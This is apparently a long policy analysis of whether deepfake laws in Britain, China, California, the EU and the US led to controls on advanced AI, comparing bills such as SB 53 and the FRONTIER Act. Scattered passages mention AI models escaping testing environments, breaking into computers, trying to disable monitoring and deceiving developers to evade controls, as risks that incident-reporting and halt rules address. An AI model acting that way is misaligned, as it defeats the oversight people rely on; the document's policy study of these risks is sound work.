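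Gabriel Alfour, who devised the new strategy, defended it in an essay in early 2026. He accused much of the AI safety community of finding sophisticated reasons to talk to politicians about anything except extinction. He made the same criticism of ControlAI's early work, saying the group had run short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, partly to get funding. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and Alfour thought the response to the briefings had proved the experts wrong.

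The essay led to an online argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading. He thought it had exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that its organisers had acted in bad faith because their real aim was to slow AI down. He also thought that, if there were no risk of extinction, substantial regulation of AI to prevent deepfakes would not be worthwhile.

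Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that the web page Habryka criticised was written for the general public and that the full arguments were in the policy report. He added that most people find non-consensual pornography morally abhorrent. He also invited Habryka to set out his case on costs and benefits, as Habryka had offered to do.

Habryka has a point about the statistics. ControlAI stated that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000% from 2022 to 2023, a figure from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. ControlAI didn't give the number of cases, and a rise from 10 to 310 would also be 3,000%. It reported that sexual deepfakes had risen by more than 400% over the same period, whereas the press release for Critch's letter gave 400% as the rise in all deepfakes from 2019 to 2023. But the campaign's basic warning that cheap generators would soon make sexual fakes far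 more common looks more credible after Grok than it did in 2024.

The charge of bad faith is harder to support. Leahy had explained the strategy to a magazine with millions of readers, and a person can sincerely believe both that deepfakes do serious harm and that they are a useful place to start. Still, a legislator who read only ControlAI's deepfake paper could easily have missed the larger aim. Supporters recruited on one issue to advance another may stop trusting the campaigners when they find out.

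Whether deepfake rules are worth the burden they impose depends on the rule. A company that already runs a hosted service can check uploaded photographs at little expense, but ending the release of open image models would heavily burden many people who have never made a deepfake. Habryka and Alfour did not distinguish between these two rules in their exchange.

### What the numbers of supporters show

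ControlAI counts 64 British legislators who publicly backed its deepfake policy between December 2023 and June 2024. Alfour's essay gives 112 supporters for the superintelligence campaign after a little more than a year. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives 125 by May 2026. The deepfake campaign therefore gained roughly ten supporters a month, and its successor roughly eight. All the totals include members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures as well as MPs.

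The deepfake campaign was slightly faster, but the two campaigns asked for different things. Politicians risk very little by opposing sexual fakes. Supporters of the second campaign had to sign a warning that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. The rest of the text, as given in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is a milder request for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Many Labour members could sign that part without departing from party policy.

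A signature is also weak evidence of what a politician will do next. One of Alfour's critics counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112. He looked up five of the signatories and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the others, he found either nothing on AI or comments on subjects such as deepfakes, Grok and the effect of data centres on the climate. Five people are too few to prove much, but politicians who sign a statement about extinction may still find deepfakes easier to talk about.

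The assessment of ControlAI's outreach compares it with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and cheapest. About three staff members handled the briefings, and roughly half the politicians they met who weren't already supporters later signed. The two assessors, lgonza and a co-author, disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They also say that ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament, which is odd, because 64 legislators had endorsed its deepfake policy only months before. The July 2024 general election removed many MPs, but not the members of the House of Lords. Either the deepfake campaign left ControlAI with almost nothing to build on, or the later campaign had a head start that the assessors overlooked.

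The direct approach has at least produced proposals that concern advanced AI. In March 2026 a group of MPs worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills of this type very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

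None of this shows what would have happened if ControlAI had kept campaigning on deepfakes, or had never done so. A better test of Leahy's idea would be whether legislators who backed the deepfake policy in 2024 and stayed in office were later more likely than similar colleagues to support controls on advanced AI. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

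## Whether deepfake laws have led to controls on advanced AI

Leahy expected governments that dealt with deepfakes to be better prepared for more powerful AI. Almost three years later, China, California, the EU and the US federal government have all passed or tried to pass laws on both subjects, so it is possible to check whether deepfake laws led to controls on advanced AI.

The order of events proves little. American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, so almost any law on the most capable models, often called a frontier law, will follow some law on deepfakes. Better evidence of a connection would be:

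- text that a later law copied from an earlier one;
- a regulator or registry that began with deepfakes and now also deals with powerful models;
- sponsors who moved from one subject to the other; and
- lawmakers who cite a deepfake law as their reason or their model.

Copied text is the most convincing evidence that a deepfake law led to controls on advanced AI, because two drafters seldom write the same paragraph independently. Shared sponsors are weaker evidence, since a few committees handle most technology bills.

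### China's algorithm registry

The clearest connection is in China. In November 2022 its internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023. The regulator published draft measures on generative AI that April, and the final measures took effect on 15 August.

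The 2023 measures cite the deep synthesis rules and require companies to label generated images and video as those rules prescribe. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also file details of its algorithm in the government registry that deepfake services were already using. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in a 2023 paper that Chinese regulators build up tools and expertise with each set of rules and reuse them in the next.

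That is close to what Leahy hoped would happen elsewhere. But the regulator created the registry before the deepfake rules, for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed, so deepfakes came in the middle of the sequence. The regulator also moved quickly largely because of ChatGPT. The deep synthesis rules already covered software that writes text and answers questions, but the regulator still decided within months that it needed more rules.

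The generative AI measures also do little to control advanced AI. They require developers to train on lawfully obtained data, but they exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model and kept it for its own research would have no duties under them. Because the main aim is to control what people read and see, officials have mostly gained practice in checking a model's answers for forbidden content, which is of limited help in finding out whether a model would resist being shut down.

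### California in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several deepfake bills, including the two election laws that Judge Mendez later struck down. Two days later he signed bills on sexual deepfakes and watermarks. On 29 September he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that the bill would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors.

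Nothing in Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 suggests that he would have signed the bill if no deepfake bills had reached his desk. Those bills could have made a veto easier, since a governor who has just signed popular laws against fakes can say he has acted on AI, and has less reason to fight the industry over a harder bill. Newsom did mention deepfakes among the current risks that the legislature's other bills addressed. But his main objection was that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, and ignored whether somebody was using a smaller one in a dangerous setting.

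The veto only delayed a frontier law. Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI, which appeared in June 2025, and three months later he signed SB 53. The new law drew on the report and on SB 1047, whose author, Senator Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 53 and had dropped the most contested parts. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest frontier bills failed and modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. None of the newer bills CSIS compares includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Two AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026 also leave it out, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

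Comparing states doesn't help much either in judging whether deepfake laws led to frontier AI laws. California, New York and Illinois have both frontier AI laws and laws on sexual deepfakes, but 45 other states also have sexual deepfake laws. If three of the 50 states were picked at random, there would be an 88% chance that all three had sexual deepfake laws.

### The bargain in the EU's omnibus

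The regulation that banned AI generators that lack adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes also gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment, exams, credit and policing. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, companies now have until 2 December 2027, or until August 2028 if the AI is a safety component in a product such as a toy or a medical device.

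The European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, in a package that contained no ban on undressing tools. The Grok scandal began the following month, and members of the European Parliament then added a ban to their negotiating position. They adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support for the final text in June was much lower. By then, members could no longer vote for the ban without also voting for the delay.

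The ban probably made the delay easier to defend, since far more voters had heard of undressing apps than of compliance deadlines. But there is little evidence that the delay passed because of the ban. Cooley says the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, which has nothing to do with deepfakes. A better explanation for why the ban and the delay were in the same law is that the ban's supporters needed a law that would pass quickly. The omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun.

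Even if there was a trade, it did not involve giving up any controls on advanced AI. The high-risk rules mainly concern what a system is used for, and a company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, got 16 more months to comply with them. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as powerful language models, are in a separate chapter. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and the omnibus did not change its timetable.

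The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required people to disclose deepfakes but had no chapter on general-purpose models. In this case too, a chatbot prompted the later rules. Legislators added the chapter in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous.

The EU has one regulator for both subjects, the AI Office. Its staff could check whether a chatbot makes fake nude images of real people and whether the company behind it has dealt with more serious risks. The first task may well teach them something useful for the second. But the EU set up the office with general-purpose models in mind, and only later used it for the ban on sexual deepfakes.

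### The White House offer

Politicians in Washington openly tried to win a ban on state AI laws by offering new protections for children and intellectual property in return. The Trump administration has wanted to stop states from regulating AI since 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the administration published a legislative framework that combined a broad ban with the new protections, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

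By June the White House was negotiating with Senator Blackburn. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it would support the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and age checks if Congress blocked some state AI laws. Blackburn's support mattered because the administration's previous attempt had lacked it. PYMNTS describes NO FAKES as a way to win her over.

The effect on advanced AI would depend on which state laws Congress blocked. Blackburn's office told Axios that the package would not displace every state law on AI or child safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the deal, says her office means "subject-matter" pre-emption, which would bar states only from legislating on topics the package covers. A package about children and digital replicas would then not affect state laws on catastrophic risk. But *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*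 (Stan, 2026) describes a much broader exchange that includes a three-year block on state AI regulation. That block could suspend California's frontier AI law without replacing it, because NO FAKES has no rules on testing or securing a model.

Within weeks the talks were in trouble. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to block, and that child-safety groups didn't want to block any. Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin instead filed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which didn't require anyone to give up state AI laws. The larger package does not appear to have passed.

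### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for federal rules on the same subject. The draft placed its main duties on developers of frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

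| Duty | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, protecting model weights and deciding on internal use | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Publish a report on each new model, including risk assessments | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same developers |
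| Hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's enactment, and again every six months | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |

Fines could reach $1 million a day. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

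The compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would exclude nearly all the software that people use to make sexual fakes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer would reach the threshold by training a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. Stability AI needed about 150,000 chip-hours to train the first Stable Diffusion model. Even if every chip ran at full speed, that is less than $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, under a five-hundredth of the threshold.

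The audits go further than the rest of the draft. An auditor would check both whether a company had followed its own plan and whether the plan was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks this would work better than the audits in Illinois's frontier AI law, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. That gives them a reason to compete by causing as little trouble as possible, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. But he also points out that while CAISI could penalise a company for not hiring an auditor, the federal draft doesn't clearly require the company to act if the auditor finds its safeguards inadequate.

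The three-year bar would apply to any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use or sell AI. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording, because the Supreme Court did so when California tried to regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of certain pork. On that view, Minnesota could probably still ban a website that digitally undresses people, but a state law ordering developers to remove sexual images from their training data would risk falling under the bar.

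The draft would also displace some existing laws on synthetic media. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Roll Call reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also displace part of California's watermarking law. Rules on advanced AI would then have removed some of the few American rules that apply to the developers of deepfake generators, which is the reverse of what Leahy had in mind.

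The draft's text came from earlier laws on frontier AI. Bullock found passages taken almost word for word from SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also traces the draft's main duties to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft contains some measures on synthetic media, but these were added to the frontier rules and were not their source. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would support tools for detecting synthetic media, and people who used AI to impersonate government officials would face extra penalties.

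Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In July she and Obernolte introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In their press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the six sponsors talk about catastrophic risk and never mention deepfakes. One refers to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

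The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the draft in one important way. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would let the Commerce Secretary order a company to suspend developing or deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also displace fewer state laws, leaving states free to protect consumers and children. The House sent the bill to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

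The Senate hasn't passed a frontier law either. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked it to approve a bill that would give a new safety board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected, partly because he thought the board would have too much power. Cruz is writing his own bill on catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

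Cruz and Klobuchar also wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so this is the best American example of sponsors moving from deepfakes to advanced AI. They may have found it easier to work together a second time. But Cruz chairs the Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology, so he would probably have been involved in a bill on advanced AI anyway. Lawmakers' comments that day were mostly about safety incidents at AI companies, competition with China and the need for binding standards.

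### What the campaigners asked for and what they got

The table compares the main demands of the 2024 open letter, ControlAI and Leahy with the law in early December 2026.

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even if the child is fictional (open letter) | Largely met in Britain and the US, mostly by laws older than the letter; the EU now also bans unsafe generators |
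| Punish people who knowingly create or spread harmful deepfakes (open letter) | Largely met for sexual fakes, though US federal law punishes only publication and threats; patchy for election fakes |
| Make developers and distributors liable if users can bypass safeguards too easily (open letter) | Partly met in the EU, for sexual fakes and child abuse material; a few US states have narrower rules |
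| Let victims sue (ControlAI) | Depends on the state in the US; the DEFIANCE Act is still a bill |
| Offer models only through access that the company can withdraw (ControlAI) | Not met |
| Make computing providers monitor customers and cut off those who make deepfakes (ControlAI) | Not met |
| Cap the computing power used for AI (Leahy) | Not met |

Governments have done the most about people who make and share fakes, and the least about the demands that would also restrain developers of advanced AI. The EU's ban comes closest to the letter's demand for safeguards that users can't easily bypass. Campaigners may have helped make that idea familiar in Brussels, where the Future of Life Institute was already calling for rules on developers in 2024, but Parliament added the ban only after the Grok scandal.

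### Stepping stone, substitute or separate track

Few governments have made developers liable, so Leahy could fairly object that nobody has tested his idea. But liability was supposed to be the easy first step, and it has been slow. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had already applied for 16 months when its ban on unsafe generators took effect. China did reuse its tools, but its regulator can issue new rules without a legislative vote, which makes reuse much easier.

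The opposite worry is that deepfake laws use up the political will to regulate AI, leaving frontier rules weaker than they would otherwise have been. Newsom's veto is weak evidence for this, because he signed a frontier law a year later. The Senate passed the American laws on sexual fakes by unanimous consent, so they took up little of its time. The White House offer is a more serious example. If Congress accepted a broad version of it, a law on digital replicas would be exchanged, among other things, for the removal of the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. This substitution is a risk but has not happened so far.

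Deepfake laws and proposals to control advanced AI appear to have developed largely separately. Scandals over fake pictures led to the deepfake laws, while ChatGPT, Mythos and models that broke into other people's computers led to the proposals on advanced AI. The most forceful American action against a model so far had no connection with synthetic media. On 12 June 2026 the government used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public, as Bullock explains. Nobody had designed those powers for AI models, but deepfake laws would not have given officials better ones.

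Even if they develop separately, deepfake laws and controls on advanced AI can influence each other in ways that the statutes don't show. A senator who has spent two years hearing from victims of sexual fakes may be more likely to distrust an AI company's promises about safety, and may never mention the reason. The bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune are writing should make it clearer whether this has happened. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave companies a fixed deadline and let a federal agency fine them for missing it. If the senators propose the same for frontier developers and cite that experience, Leahy will have his first good American example.

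## Controls on model development that synthetic-media laws leave out

Rules on how companies build powerful models exist, but almost none are in synthetic-media laws. The table lists the main laws, bills and promises.

| Instrument | Position in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models on the EU market, with stricter duties above $10^{25}$ FLOP |
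| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Nearly the same companies |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | In committee | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, in three tiers |
| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Leaked in October 2026; under revision | Frontier developers |
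| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Introduced in September 2026 | Anyone building superintelligent AI or certain precursors |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (US) | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six companies |

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the use of more than $10^{23}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations) in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,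 whichever is higher.

The American laws set a higher threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the recent state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figure and adds two higher tiers for developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion.

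The bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. Most state deepfake laws would remain in force, because states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI.

### A small image model and a large text model

Stability AI's 150,000 chip-hours for the first Stable Diffusion model were on Nvidia's A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data. If the chips reached 35% of their maximum speed, the training took about:

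$$150{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 312 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \approx 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The model's training compute is below the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model, and is about 1/170 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 1/1,700 of the American threshold. Deepfake laws still apply to someone who posts a fake nude made with the model and to a company that builds an app on it.

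Suppose a laboratory trains a text model with $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training would take about 33 days on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips at the same 35% utilization. The laboratory keeps the model on its own servers and uses it to write code and design experiments, so none of the deepfake laws applies.

Deepfake laws have good reason not to use computing-power thresholds. Adapting an image model to one woman's face takes so little computing power that any threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many harmless hobby projects. Computing power is a more useful measure for advanced AI, because training the most capable models takes a lot of it and developers have to plan for it in advance.

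### The AI Act's exemption for research and development

The text model in this example could also be exempt from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research.

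Recital 97 also exempts some finished models. A company has no duties for a model that it uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would probably cover a model that the laboratory used to design its next model, but probably not one that screened requests to a public chatbot. A model that wrote training data for the chatbot is harder to classify, because a lawyer could argue either that the data is essential to the product or that it is only part of development.

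The exemption makes sense in a product-safety law, because a defective product usually hurts nobody until somebody buys it, and a university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment. But a thief can steal an AI model before its release, and a capable model might escape the laboratory's control during a test.

The Commission has narrowed the gap a little. Its guidelines expect providers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks throughout a model's life, starting with the main training run. This covers companies that plan to sell such a model in the EU, but a company that trains one without ever intending to sell it can argue that it is not a provider.

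### The controls compared

| Control | Nearest duty on synthetic media | Why it falls short | Where the control exists or is proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Filing an algorithm with China's registry | Applies only to public services | EU, above $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Showing that safeguards against sexual fakes work (EU) | Concerns forbidden pictures | EU; Hawley-Blumenthal bill; partly in SB 53, RAISE and FRONTIER |
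| Written safety framework | Large platforms' risk reports (EU) | Concern a platform's services | SB 53; RAISE; FRONTIER |
| Security of weights | None | Deepfake laws let developers publish weights | EU; SB 53; RAISE; FRONTIER |
| Rules for internal use | Offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images (Britain) | Depends on what the tool is for | SB 53; FRONTIER |
| Incident reports | Victims' removal requests (US) | Start with a published picture | EU; SB 53; RAISE; FRONTIER |
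| Whistleblower protection | None | Victims and users can't see inside a laboratory | SB 53; EU |
| Power to halt | Order to withdraw an unsafe generator (EU) | Applies once the product is available | FRONTIER; weaker in Anthropic's draft; EU for models on the market |
| Licence to train | None | Companies judge their own safeguards | No law in force |
| Limits on AI that builds better AI | None | The work produces no fakes | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; some provisions in Anthropic's draft |

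### Notice of large training runs

A government can't inspect a dangerous model it doesn't know about. China's registry shows officials which algorithms can influence public opinion, but a company has to file only when it offers a service to the public.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the $10^{25}$ threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The laboratory with 100,000 chips would cross it on the fourth day of training. Because it would have booked the chips months earlier, it would know this in advance and might have to notify the Commission before training began, if it planned to sell the model in the EU.

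None of the American laws or bills described here requires notice of a particular training run. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file a statement and pay a fee before developing a frontier model. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and whom to contact, and the government could not refuse permission on the grounds that the next model looked dangerous. The fine for training without a statement would be $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with a billion-dollar budget.

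### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The tests a company needs to comply with the EU's ban on unsafe generators do not measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk require such tests, including adversarial ones.

California lets each large developer choose its own tests, but the developer must describe in its framework how it looks for catastrophic capabilities and publish a summary of the results when it releases a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further and require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Like the duties on generators, this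 requirement would apply at release, so the department might never test a model that stayed in the laboratory.

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months.

The standard they would apply is surprisingly permissive, because safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 4% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be only $400 billion. The benefits and the damage might also fall on different people. Probably no one could estimate either figure well enough for the comparison to mean much.

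### Written safety frameworks

X's risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok, which suggests how little a document can achieve if nobody checks it.

SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. But each developer sets its own thresholds, which weakens the requirement. If a developer promises to investigate only once a model can design an entire weapon unaided, it can keep that promise and still release a model that is dangerous in the hands of an expert.

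The FRONTIER Act tries to fix this by requiring a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. Large developers would also be audited annually on whether they had kept their own promises. Anthropic's draft gives no official an equivalent power to set standards, which is why Hashim (2026) calls it "remarkably rigid" in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

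The White House commitment addresses some of the same issues but has no legal force. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. It also promised an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive their reports. The promise to monitor during training is a development control, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it.

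### Security of the weights

Synthetic-media laws do not require developers to protect a model's weights from theft. The EU ban allows developers to publish an image generator's weights if the safeguards are good enough, so it is not meant to keep weights secret. For advanced AI, theft could defeat every other control, because the thief would have no reason to keep the filters or cooperate with an auditor.

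The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to secure the model and the buildings and computers that hold it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a company's framework to cover the security of model weights, but they don't set a minimum level of security, although the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could. A company preparing only for ordinary criminals might choose very different protections from one preparing for a foreign intelligence service.

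The FRONTIER Act refers to "nonpublic" model weights but does not forbid developers from publishing them. Publication would count as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to reassess the catastrophic risk and publish a new report. The reassessment would at least come before publication, which cannot be reversed. The bill does not require official approval first, though the government could try to block an imminently dangerous release with an emergency order.

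### Models used only inside the company

Britain's offence of possessing a generator made for child abuse images is a rare synthetic-media rule that applies even if nothing is released. Banning possession works because such a tool has no lawful use outside authorised testing. A powerful text model has many lawful uses, so a law has to regulate how a company runs it instead of forbidding possession.

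SB 53 requires large developers to consider the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send a summary of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries for the Commerce Department and extend outside assessments to internal use.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both have a gap where they depend on revenue. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would not be a large developer under either law, so it would owe no framework and no summaries of internal risk. Under the FRONTIER Act it would still have to report serious incidents and obey an emergency order. In the EU it could rely on the exemption for research. A company that tried to build a very powerful model before selling anything would therefore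 face the lightest rules. The two laws cover today's leading companies much better, because those companies all have large sales.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Victims of sexual deepfakes can report them, but nobody outside an AI developer is likely to notice that a model has tried to disable its monitoring. The law therefore has to require developers to report such attempts or protect employees who do.

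| | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |

The EU requires reports "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice for these models suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion spares companies from reporting every test that succeeds in provoking deception. But a developer may first learn from such a test that a model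 will deceive it, and the government might not hear of that until the next quarterly summary.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer in another department who sees such a danger may not be protected. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but if the Act exempts an internal model, an employee who reports a concern about it may not be reporting a breach.

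The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. An employee could report an incident through the same confidential channel as any member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her if it identified her. California's whistleblower protection would probably still apply, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

### The power to stop a model

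The AI Office can order an unsafe image generator off the EU market, and the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model already on that market. Neither power was designed for a model still in training. Two proposals before Congress offer quite different ways to stop a model at that stage.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, with court review later | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitions it |
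| What the order can cover | Development, release or internal use | Release or use |
| Outside evaluators | Licensed; must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | Registered, but certify themselves; must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Weight of official judgement | The court overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | The court decides every question without deference |
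| Other authorities | No other federal body may act on this ground | The same, and state legislatures and courts may not suspend a model on this ground |

The Secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and decide within another 30 days. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Unless it stated otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming the model. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

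Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

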